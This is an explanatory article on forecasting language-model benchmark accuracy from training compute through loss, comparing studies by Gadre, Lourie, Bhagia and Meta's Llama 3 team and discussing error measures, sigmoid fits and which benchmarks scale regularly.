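# Which benchmarks can be forecast from compute through loss to accuracy

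## How accuracy is forecast from compute through loss, and how the forecast is scored

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers pretrain it by running a huge body of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave those tokens, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. Pretraining lowers the loss directly, and accuracy usually rises as the loss falls, but nothing in the procedure guarantees how fast.

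Developers want to know how accurate a model will be before they pay to train it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports that the largest model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps), while the runs used for forecasting stopped at 10^22. The team also used small runs to compare candidate mixtures of training data. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) forecasts two target models from the openly published OLMo 2 family, using ladder models that took less than 1% of the targets' combined compute. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reliable forecast would also show safety teams at what scale a dangerous capability is likely to appear.

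Researchers call the fitted curves scaling laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they inform major investment decisions, but describes them as empirical regularities that may break down beyond the compute and data already observed.

### Why the forecast goes through a loss

Extending a plot of the ladder models' accuracy against compute doesn't give a reliable forecast on many benchmarks. Small models score near zero on hard problems, or near chance, and a flat row of points is compatible with almost any continuation. The loss usually keeps falling at these sizes. For example, a model with 400 million parameters can give the right answer slightly more probability than one with 200 million, even if both still rank a wrong answer first.

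Loss also combines the effects of model size and training data in one number. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which models with the same pretraining loss tended to reach the same accuracy, even when they differed in size and in the amount of text they were trained on. If that holds, accuracy can be forecast in two stages. The first stage predicts the target model's loss from its size, training data or compute, and the second converts that loss into an accuracy.

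The split also gives stage two far more data points than there are finished models, because each checkpoint, a saved state from the middle of a training run, supplies both a loss and an accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 ladder models and got about 1,400 such pairs from them.

The methods above don't cover post-training, when developers tune a model to follow instructions and its scores change again. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the accuracy that post-trained models can reach from a given pretraining budget.

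### One question in three answer formats

Accuracy depends on how the evaluator asks the question. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating language models, uses this example from the science benchmark ARC-Easy: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

In ranked classification, the prompt contains the question without the options. The evaluator appends each option to the prompt, measures the probability the model gives to the option's text, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Evaluators therefore often divide the log-probability by the answer's length, or compare it with the log-probability of the same text without the question.

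In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all four options with letters, and the model only has to give the correct letter the highest probability. Small models are bad at this. On ARC-Challenge, which is harder than ARC-Easy, Gu and colleagues found that the weakest eight of their 15 models scored close to chance in the multiple-choice format but above chance in ranked classification, which ranks the answer texts. The strongest models do better with multiple choice. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% in that format and 69.0% in ranked classification.

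In the remaining format, the model writes its answer freely. A program then extracts the final answer and checks whether it exactly matches the reference, here "iron". For programming tasks, the evaluator runs the code against tests. Guessing rarely succeeds in this format, so small models often score near zero.

Bhagia and colleagues mainly forecast ranked-classification accuracy, because their ladder models give a usable signal in that format. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the same model family, OLMo 2, scores each model in both formats on multiple-choice tasks and keeps the better result. A ranked-classification forecast can therefore be right and still be well below the published score.

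For the sample question, task loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, "iron", given the question, divided by the answer's length in bytes. If a model gives "iron" a probability of one in eight, that is 3 bits over four bytes, or 0.75 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes makes it easier to compare models that use different tokens. Task loss does not include the probability of "magma", although that may well decide whether the model gets the question right. Validation loss is the average prediction loss on held-out general text, often the web corpus C4, so a single value has to be used for every benchmark. That value also depends on the corpus, and there is no settled rule for choosing one.

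Eleven benchmarks appear repeatedly in tests of these forecasts. The option counts for the first ten come from Gu and colleagues. A few ARC questions have three or five options instead of four.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Options | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam-style questions from 57 subjects | 4 | 25% |
| HellaSwag | The sensible continuation of a short scene | 4 | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Grade-school science, harder questions | 4 | 25% |
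| ARC-Easy | Grade-school science, easier questions | 4 | 25% |
| PIQA | The workable way to reach a physical goal | 2 | 50% |
| Social IQa | Motives and reactions in social situations | 3 | 33% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 5 | 20% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science applied to new cases | 4 | 25% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 2 | 50% |
| Winogrande | The right candidate for a blank in a sentence | 2 | 50% |
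| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems, solved in writing | none | about 0% |

### The two formulas

Stage one commonly uses a curve from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, better known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The forecaster fits A, α, B, β and E to the ladder models. A and α set how much loss a model's limited size adds and how quickly that amount shrinks as N grows. B and β do the same for limited training data as D grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, which for general text should be the entropy of the language. Hoffmann and colleagues chose this form because it separates the unavoidable loss from the loss due to limited size and the loss due to limited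 data, each of which shrinks with diminishing returns.

Some forecasters replace N and D with total compute C, which is roughly 6 × N × D. The Llama Team did this, fitting a straight-line relation between training FLOPs and the normalised log-likelihood of correct answers. This works if all the models balance size and data optimally. Otherwise it loses information, because a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for long can use the same compute but end at different losses.

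The formula's predictions are sensitive to how its constants are fitted and rounded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a published figure and refitted the curve. They got 1.82 for E where the original had 1.69, and 0.37 for β where it had 0.28, because the original optimiser had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training length, the two fits give losses of about 1.97 and 1.92, a small difference that can become a large one in accuracy if the curve from loss to accuracy is steep. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula also predicts less accurately as the compute gap between the fitted models and the predicted ones widens.

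Stage two, in the version of Bhagia and colleagues, is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Acc is accuracy as a fraction, and e is the base of the natural logarithm. The fitted parameter b is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as the loss falls. The parameter a is negative and gives the drop from that ceiling to the floor, so the floor is a + b. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the drop, and k sets its steepness. The curve has this shape because a model with a high loss scores near chance, a model with a very low loss answers nearly every question correctly, and accuracy has to move from one level to the other in between. On MMLU the fit gives b = 1.00 and a = −0.74, so the floor is 26%, almost exactly chance level. The ceiling is closer to an assumption than a finding, because the ladder models are too small to come near it and Bhagia and colleagues added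 an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to constrain the fit.

For ARC-Easy, the source of the question about the Earth's core, the published stage-one fit can be applied to the OLMo 2 model with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens. It gives 0.026 for limited size, 0.020 for limited training and 0.56 for E, which add up to a task loss of about 0.61. Stage two converts that loss to an accuracy of about 76%, though the last digit is uncertain because the published parameters are rounded. The model scored about 85%. The stage-one error that Bhagia and colleagues report implies that its true task loss was roughly 0.53, which is below the fitted E. On a benchmark's answers, then, E is only a value fitted to the small models, and a larger model's loss can fall below it.

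The same error in the predicted task loss changes the accuracy forecast more on some benchmarks than on others. At the steepest point of the fitted curves, an error of 0.01 shifts the forecast by about 2.3 points on HellaSwag and about half a point on CommonsenseQA.

### Measures of error

Absolute error is the gap between forecast and measured accuracy, in percentage points. Relative error divides that gap by the measured accuracy. The errors that Bhagia and colleagues publish imply that their 7-billion-parameter target model scored about 49% on OpenBookQA and 85% on ARC-Easy. A 5-point miss at those scores is a relative error of about 10% on OpenBookQA and about 6% on ARC-Easy, so ranking benchmarks by relative error makes OpenBookQA look less predictable even when the forecasts miss both by the same number of points.

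Papers use the percentage sign for different measures of error. Bhagia and colleagues give relative errors, while *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a mean absolute error of 3.56%, in points of accuracy, for a conventional curve across 66 tasks. Neither measure allows for chance level. An error of five points is a tenth of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on PIQA, and a fifteenth on MMLU.

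Fitting error is the gap between a curve and the data it was fitted to, and it is a poor guide to the curve's error on an unseen larger model. In stage one, Bhagia and colleagues' curves missed the ladder models' task losses by 0.2% to 1.2% on average, depending on the benchmark. The same curves missed the two target models' task losses by 5.2% and 6.6%, averaged over eight benchmarks.

End-to-end error is the error of the final accuracy forecast when stage two uses the loss predicted by stage one. It can be smaller than the error of either stage alone, because the two errors can cancel. On BoolQ, the forecast for the smaller target was off by 11.4% in the loss, and by 4.3% in accuracy when stage two received the true loss. The end-to-end forecast was within 1.8% of the measured accuracy, but this is hard to count as a success of the method because the errors cancelled.

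### Three meanings of "predictable"

Bhagia and colleagues consider a benchmark predictable if the end-to-end error on a particular target model is small. Their errors ranged from under one point to eleven. This is the most direct test, and it measures what a developer wants to know before starting an expensive run. But it gives only one error per benchmark and target, and a small error can be due to luck, as BoolQ shows.

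Lourie and colleagues judge a task by whether the results of many models fall near a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiation. They found this pattern, called regular scaling, on 18 of 46 tasks. This test uses more models, so a lucky prediction matters less. But it measures only fitting error, which doesn't show how far off the line would be for a much larger model.

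The same authors also look for a trend that holds when the setup changes, such as with a different prompt, architecture or number of answer options. CommonsenseQA fails this test because its accuracy rose and fell with scale in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's.

The same benchmark can pass one of these standards and fail another. Lourie and colleagues count a task as irregular if its accuracy follows a sigmoid, because the later rise is hard to predict from the flat part of the curve. Bhagia and colleagues assume a sigmoid for every benchmark they forecast. The two approaches are only partly comparable, because Lourie and colleagues plot accuracy against validation loss, while Bhagia and colleagues mostly use task loss. Still, a benchmark could fail the straight-line test and have a forecast error of only one point, provided the ladder models' accuracy had already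 risen above the flat part of the curve.

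## Forty-six tasks re-examined: 18 scaled regularly

The 46 tasks come from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, predicted a large model's average error over 17 benchmarks to within a fraction of a per cent. Lourie and colleagues later examined the study's scores task by task and found regular scaling on only 18 of 46, or 39%. The two findings are compatible, because an average can be smooth when many of the tasks in it are not. The re-analysis contains no forecasts, so it is hard to judge how far the 39% bears on forecasting.

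### The forecast of an average

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, though all but nine of the models have 411 million or fewer. They used three text corpora, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, so that their conclusions would not depend on just one. They also varied training length, measured by the token multiplier M = D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter, from 5 to 640. In this setup, a multiplier of about 20 gives roughly the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Developers often train well past that point because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a large one.

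For stage one the team took the Chinchilla formula and assumed that its two exponents, α and β, are equal. Since compute C is about 6 × N × D, the formula can then be rewritten in terms of C and M:

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

Here η is half the shared exponent, and a and b are rescaled versions of A and B. At any fixed multiplier, the part of the loss above E shrinks as the same power of compute, so changing the multiplier only moves the curve up or down. The team fitted the four constants to five small models, four with a multiplier of 20 and one with 320. The fitted curve predicted the C4 validation loss of two much larger RedPajama runs, each with a relative error of 0.7%. One had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, and the other had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens.

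Stage two converts the validation loss into an error rate, the share of questions the model gets wrong:

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constant ε is the error rate of a very weak model, and k and γ set how far and how fast the error rate drops as the loss falls. To fit these three constants, the team added a model with 1.4 billion parameters and a multiplier of 20, for six models in all. This raised the total compute from 2.4 × 10^19 to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOPs. Each target model took more than 20 times as much compute as all six combined.

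Lourie and colleagues fitted a formula of this form to each task. In an invented four-option task with ε = 0.75, k = 6 and γ = 1, accuracy is 36%, 43% and 55% at losses of 4, 3.5 and 3. These points curve upwards when plotted against the loss but lie on a straight line when plotted against e^(−L), which is what a straight line after a transformation of the loss means in practice. The formula has no ceiling and gives an accuracy of 106% at a loss of 2, so it can only describe a task over a limited range of losses.

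Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks in the average from 46 evaluations in LLM Foundry, an open-source evaluation package. They kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. The 17 include ARC-Easy, BoolQ, CommonsenseQA, PIQA and five tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many researchers. HellaSwag is counted twice, once with ten worked examples in the prompt and once with none. Gadre and colleagues excluded MMLU because the models scored close to chance on it, but they report that adding such tasks back does not invalidate the result.

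Gadre and colleagues give the relative errors below, by training corpus, for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Forecast | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| LAMBADA | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

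These percentages are relative to the measured error rate, so they are larger than errors relative to accuracy on any task the model mostly gets right. Suppose a model answers 70% of HellaSwag correctly. Its error rate is 30%, so a relative error of 80% means the forecast was off by 24 percentage points. The same miss would be 34% relative to accuracy. The percentages are also absolute values, so the table doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low.

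People tend to remember the 0.05% error, but it was probably partly luck. If the average error rate were 40%, that would be a miss of 0.02 points, and two training runs of the same model would probably differ by more. The forecasts missed by 2.94% for the RefinedWeb model and 3.6% for the 1.4-billion-parameter target. At the same 40% error rate, those would be misses of 1.2 and 1.4 points, which is still good. The precision also depends heavily on one model. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the stage-two fit, the error on RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

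They describe forecasts for single tasks as much noisier and leave accurate ones to future work. With three constants fitted to only six models, one odd score can shift the extrapolated curve a lot, so the HellaSwag figures may reflect the small number of models as much as anything about HellaSwag. The forecast for OpenBookQA, which is not one of the 17, went from the best single-task forecast in the table to a mediocre one when only the training corpus changed.

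### Why an average is easier to forecast than its parts

Four invented tasks and three model sizes are enough to show the effect. For each task, the forecaster draws a straight line through the small and medium models' scores and extends it by one equal step to predict the large model's score.

| Task | Small | Medium | Large, forecast | Large, measured | Forecast minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
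| A | 30% | 45% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 50% | 45% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| C | 35% | 45% | 55% | 35% | +20 |
| D | 25% | 25% | 25% | 45% | −20 |
| Average | 35% | 40% | 45% | 45% | 0 |

Task A improves steadily, and task B gets steadily worse. Task C improves and then falls back, and task D stays at chance and then jumps. But the average of the four rises by five points at each step. The forecast for the average is perfect, while the forecasts for two of the individual tasks are wrong by 20 points.

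Averaging also reduces random scatter. If each of 17 scores varies by about 2 points for unrelated reasons, their average varies by about half a point (2 divided by the square root of 17).

Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the tasks share. If stage one predicts too high a loss, the accuracy forecast will be too low on every task that improves with scale. Tasks C and D cancel out because one got worse at the same model size at which the other improved sharply, and that may not happen at the next size up. There is also less change to predict in an average. In the example, the average gains 10 points from the small model to the large one, while task A gains 30.

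Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. CommonsenseQA is one of the 17 tasks in the well-predicted average, and Lourie and colleagues found that its accuracy in this study rises and falls as the loss improves. A developer can still use the average to compare two training recipes, but it is of little use for predicting whether the next model will be able to do one particular thing.

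### Aggregates in other studies

The contrast between averages and single tasks was known before the 104 models existed. David Owen's 2023 analysis for Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, collected published scores for 36 model sizes from 11 model families, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen did not have measured losses for these models, so he used a scaling law to calculate each model's loss from its parameter count and training tokens, then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to benchmark performance. To test the fit, he held out the models with the lowest losses and forecast their scores from the rest.

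Across a tenfold increase in compute, the forecasts of aggregate performance on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, missed by 6 percentage points on average. Forecasts for single BIG-Bench tasks were less accurate. More than half had errors below 10%, but a minority had much larger errors, especially on tasks scored by multiple choice. The single-task forecasts still beat both chance and a simple baseline that used each task's average.

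Owen's six-point error is much larger than the error Gadre and colleagues reported for their average. They point out that Owen's models differ in architecture, training code, optimiser and data, all of which they standardised in their own. Owen's result may be closer to what an outsider can achieve with other companies' models. The distinction between aggregates and single tasks is also loose, since Owen treats MMLU as an aggregate while Lourie and colleagues count its 57 subjects as one task.

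Owen also suggests that some earlier work found single tasks unpredictable because it covered only a few models. Tasks that seemed unpredictable from three or four points were predictable, though imperfectly, with a longer series of models. He adds that a forecast requires some progress on the task, because a steep rise is hard to predict from low scores alone.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, also found that mean accuracy varied smoothly with loss, in a setting that the older studies did not cover. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on text that was repeated many times or paraphrased by another model. They then plotted mean accuracy over LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and two reading-comprehension benchmarks, RACE and SQuAD, against validation loss. Runs of every size and both kinds of extra data fell on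 a single curve. The same was true of each of the five tasks when plotted alone, whereas only 18 of the 46 re-examined tasks scaled regularly.

The comparison favors the newer study. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy only on benchmarks where small models already score above random. For GSM8K and others where small models score near random, they measured the loss on the reference answer instead. All their models share an architecture and a source corpus, and they judged the accuracy curves by eye, without forecasting accuracy for a held-out model. When they tested stage one on larger models, a loss formula fitted to the models with 14 million and 30 million parameters missed the losses of models 2 to 20 times larger by about 8%. With an error that large in the predicted loss, an accuracy forecast would be unreliable even if the curve from loss to accuracy were smooth.

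*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports a related but weaker result. A training recipe adapted to repeated text lowered both validation loss and HellaSwag task loss for models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters. This supports a link between the two losses on one benchmark, but does not show how either converts into accuracy.

### Sorting the 46 tasks

Lourie and colleagues used the scores and validation losses that Gadre and colleagues had published, rather than training new models. They plotted accuracy against loss for each of the 46 tasks and sorted the plots into six classes. They call the regular class "predictable".

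| Class | What accuracy does as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Regular | Rises, with little scatter around the trend |
| Inverse | Falls |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling |
| Noisy | Rises, but with wide scatter around the trend |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or scatters too much for a trend to be visible |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off |

Eighteen tasks fall into the regular class, and the other 28 are spread across the five irregular classes. CommonsenseQA, for example, is nonmonotonic. Some of the 28 still improve with scale, since accuracy rises in both the noisy and the breakthrough classes.

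The authors sorted the tasks by judgement, without a numerical threshold. A task is regular if accuracy rises "without too much variation around the trend", and the person looking at the plot decides how much is too much. They argue that a formal rule would have tied the conclusions to one particular formula, and that researchers could disagree about the rule just as they can about individual tasks. That is fair, but a rule would at least let someone else repeat the count and get 18. Each task that a second reader moves into or out of the regular class changes the headline figure by about two percentage points.

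The description of the regular class also changed between versions, though the number of tasks in it stayed the same. In the July 2025 preprint, Lourie and colleagues described a close fit to a straight line after a transformation of the loss. The version published that November, in the *Findings* of the language-processing conference EMNLP, uses the looser definition.

The published version gives an R² value beside each plot. The authors fitted the exponential curve of Gadre and colleagues to every task, and R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the curve accounts for. They reported it as a measure of how closely each task follows the curve and did not use it as a cut-off.

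R² would have been a poor test of whether a task can be forecast. The limits on the constants allow the fitted curve to rise or stay flat as the loss falls, but never to drop. On a task with inverse scaling, the best available curve is therefore a flat line with an R² near zero, even if accuracy declines smoothly. A task that stays at chance for every model also gets an R² near zero. Yet both could be forecast, the first by extrapolating the decline with a different formula and the second by assuming that accuracy stays at chance.

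R² also depends on how much accuracy changes across the models, so it can differ widely between two tasks that the right curve would predict with the same error. Suppose accuracy scatters by 3 points around the trend on both tasks, and the models are spread evenly along each trend. R² is about 0.96 for a task where accuracy rises from 25% to 75%, but about 0.19 for one where it rises from 25% to 30%.

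### What the 39% measures

Lourie and colleagues held out no models, so their 39% is the share of tasks that scaled regularly, not the share that were forecast successfully. Forecasts may still succeed on some of the other 61%.

HellaSwag followed a regular trend but was still forecast poorly. In the re-analysis, with the loss measured on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama follow the same HellaSwag curve. Yet Gadre and colleagues' forecasts missed the error rate by 80% for C4 and 26% for RedPajama. A common curve may well exist, but six models were too few to find it.

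The breakthrough class is the most debatable part of the count. Its tasks follow a sigmoid, the same curve that Owen and Bhagia and colleagues fit in stage two. A forecaster has a fair chance of extrapolating that curve once some of the models have risen above its initial flat part.

The exponential curve and the sigmoid are also closer relatives than the two classes suggest. When the loss is well above the sigmoid's midpoint L₀, the sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential:

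chance + rise / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))) ≈ chance + rise × e^(−k(L − L₀))

Here k is the sigmoid's steepness, and "rise" is the distance from chance to the ceiling. For a four-option task with a ceiling of 100%, the rise is 75 points. At a loss 3/k above the midpoint, the sigmoid gives 28.6% and the exponential gives 28.7%. At 2/k above the midpoint, they give 33.9% and 35.2%, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. At the midpoint, the sigmoid gives 62.5% and the exponential gives 100%.

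The same benchmark could count as regular in a study of small models and as a breakthrough in a study that includes larger ones, because its class also depends on the range of losses the models cover. A sigmoid would describe more than 18 of the tasks, but a good fit, whether sigmoid or exponential, is not itself a forecast.

The training runs in this study used little compute by current standards. The largest took about 7.6 × 10^21 FLOPs, roughly 5,000 times less than the largest Llama 3 model. On 29 of the 46 evaluations, no model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance, however long it trained. Some of the trendless tasks are probably too hard for models of this size. Lourie and colleagues attribute the missing trend on BoolQ in another group's data to a similar problem, a narrow range of losses. Tasks that scaled regularly could also stop doing so with larger models,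 as accuracy nears its ceiling and the exponential curve no longer fits.

The 46 tasks are not a random sample of all benchmarks, so the 39% that scaled regularly is not an estimate for benchmarks in general, let alone for the harder ones that developers report today. The tasks are what one software package happened to contain, with HellaSwag in it twice and several tasks from BIG-Bench. Even if the sample were random, 18 out of 46 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 26% to 54%. The authors reply that the tasks and corpora are well known and widely used, which answers the suspicion that they went looking for odd cases but does not make the sample representative.

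Faults in the test files can also produce irregular curves. An early version of LLM Foundry marked wrong answers as correct on Social IQa, and Gadre and colleagues used that version for at least some of their experiments. Lourie and colleagues noticed this and left Social IQa out of their analysis. When the answer key is wrong, a model can score worse as it gets better at the task, which would look like inverse scaling.

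Lourie and colleagues have a strong case for a more modest claim, that a forecaster cannot assume regular scaling on a new task and has to check for it with plots and standard regression diagnostics. A few clear counterexamples on popular benchmarks would be enough to support this, and they have 28 candidates. A more lenient reader might classify some noisy tasks as regular, and a forecaster could fit the breakthrough tasks with a sigmoid. Tasks on which accuracy falls, or rises and then falls, would still be a problem for any method that assumes a lower loss means a higher score.

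The authors acknowledge two limits. First, all their data come from two existing studies, the one by Gadre and colleagues and another they used to check whether trends survive a change of setup, and the two may share unnoticed biases. Second, they call the forecasts unreliable only under current practice. They note that neural networks were notoriously hard to train until researchers learned how to design, initialise and optimise them, and that better ways of measuring and fitting could similarly make accuracy forecasts reliable. Researchers at Apple have since made a more optimistic claim for a method that predicts accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting loss.

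## The same benchmark under different experimental conditions

Two-stage forecasts of ARC-Challenge accuracy have a mixed record. Meta reports that its forecast for Llama 3 405B was slightly too low. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for the two OLMo 2 models were too low by 10.4 and 11.1 points. Both groups predicted a task loss and converted it to accuracy with a sigmoid, so the difference in error must come from the details of their setups.

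### ARC-Challenge in Llama 3 and OLMo 2

The forecast in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* started from small training runs at compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs. The team trained models of several sizes at each budget, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters overall. At a fixed budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so validation loss falls and then rises as model size increases. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the compute-optimal model. In stage one, the team then related compute to task loss for these models.

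Meta used the same runs to estimate that a compute-optimal flagship would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. The model it trained had 405 billion parameters and used 15.6 trillion tokens. This was close to compute-optimal, as the first stage of the forecast requires because it predicts loss from compute alone.

For stage two, the team added models from Llama 2, an older family with different training data and a different tokenizer. Training the flagship took almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model, but 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs, so stage one had to extrapolate much further than stage two. The paper describes the stage-one gap as four orders of magnitude, though 3,800 is closer to three and a half.

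| | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | 405B | 7B and 13B |
| Input to stage one | Compute | Parameters and training tokens |
| Target's compute relative to the largest small run | 3,800 times | About 80 and 200 times |
| Models in stage two | Small runs and Llama 2 | Ladder models |
| Reported miss | "Only slightly underestimates", with no number | 10.4 and 11.1 points too low |

The input to stage one may explain part of the difference. When Bhagia and colleagues used compute alone as the input, their error in predicting ARC-Challenge task loss fell from 7.0% to 2.4% for the 7B model and from 9.4% to 3.5% for the 13B. The errors on ARC-Easy also fell by more than half. These improvements are surprising because both models were trained far beyond the compute-optimal point, where compute alone should predict less accurately. On MMLU, the 7B error rose as expected, from 1.3%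 to 4.3%. The compute-only curve has three constants instead of five, so noise in a few ladder models may have distorted it less.

A better loss forecast would have removed only about half of the error. Even when given the 7B model's true task loss, stage two mispredicted the model's ARC-Challenge accuracy by 7.6% in relative terms, or nearly 5 percentage points. The OLMo 2 ladder had no equivalent of the Llama 2 models to show how accuracy changes at lower losses.

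The two forecasts also probably fell on different parts of the sigmoid. The 7B model's accuracy, about 61%, is almost exactly where the fitted ARC-Challenge curve is steepest. An error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the forecast there by about 1.2 points, compared with about 0.3 points at 95% accuracy on the same curve. Meta's post-trained flagship scored 96.9%. If the pretrained model scored close to that, a fairly large error in its predicted loss would have changed the accuracy forecast only slightly.

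A score in the nineties would also suggest that the multiple-choice format was used, because Llama 3 70B did far better on this benchmark in that format than in the ranked classification format that Bhagia and colleagues used for their forecasts. The two groups may therefore have forecast quite different quantities under the name ARC-Challenge.

I would not put much weight on Meta's result as evidence that ARC-Challenge is predictable.

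It covers one model and the one benchmark Meta chose to show, and it gives no number for the forecast error, so the error can't be compared with those for OLMo 2.

### Task loss and C4 loss

Bhagia and colleagues also ran their forecasts with validation loss on C4 instead of task loss between the two stages, keeping the same ladder models, targets and questions. The table gives the absolute errors in points, with averages calculated from the rows.

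| Benchmark | 7B, task loss | 7B, C4 loss | 13B, task loss | 13B, C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
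| Average | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

For the 7B model, ARC-Challenge goes from the worst forecast of the eight benchmarks to the second best, while HellaSwag drops from among the best to among the worst. The models and their scores are the same in both columns, so a ranking of benchmarks by predictability partly reflects how well each one suits the chosen loss.

Which loss is better overall depends on whether one counts benchmarks or averages the errors. Task loss gives the smaller error on four of the eight benchmarks for the 7B model and on six for the 13B. C4 loss gives the smaller average error for both models because it avoids task loss's very large misses on the two ARC sets. Bhagia and colleagues describe C4 loss as producing higher errors overall, which fits the count for the 13B model but not the averages.

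With C4 loss, the same stage-one forecast is used for all eight benchmarks. That forecast was 2.0% too low for the 7B model and 3.8% too low for the 13B, and a loss forecast that is too low raises every accuracy forecast. The end-to-end error grew on all eight benchmarks from the 7B model to the 13B, and C4 loss's advantage in average error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.7. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, but the advantage may not hold for a much larger model.

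The ARC forecasts based on task loss instead predicted a loss that was too high. Switching to C4 loss replaced this large overestimate with a smaller underestimate. Luck may partly explain why the error on ARC-Challenge was only 0.9 points, since an underestimated C4 loss could offset a stage-two curve that runs too low.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest that C4 loss may predict some benchmarks well because C4's text overlaps with their subject matter. They warn that it may fail on tasks from other domains, and generally recommend a task-specific loss. A developer who followed that recommendation would have had the ten-point error on ARC-Challenge. Getting the 0.9-point error would have required choosing C4 loss for this benchmark before seeing the target's score.

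### Ten tasks in two studies

The OLMo 2 comparison changes only the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared the study by Gadre and colleagues with DataDecide, a suite of models that Magnusson and colleagues (2025) built to compare training corpora. The two studies differ in many ways but share ten benchmarks.

DataDecide didn't come with losses on C4, so Lourie and colleagues computed them for 200 of its checkpoints. The checkpoints cover five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five corpora and eight points in training. With both sets of models plotted against C4 loss, three benchmarks illustrate how much the trends can differ.

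| Benchmark | Gadre and colleagues | DataDecide |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy rises and falls as the loss improves | Clean, regular curve |
| BoolQ | Visible upward trend | No trend |
| MMLU | Upward trend | Upward trend with a different shape and amount of noise |

BoolQ is the easiest to explain, because the DataDecide models cover a narrower range of losses. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points for each unit that loss falls, and individual scores scatter by about 3 points. Models whose losses differ by at most 0.3 would show a gain of at most 3 points, which the scatter could hide. Over a range of two units, the gain would be 20 points and easy to see. In that case, the lack of a trend would be due more to the choice of models than to BoolQ.

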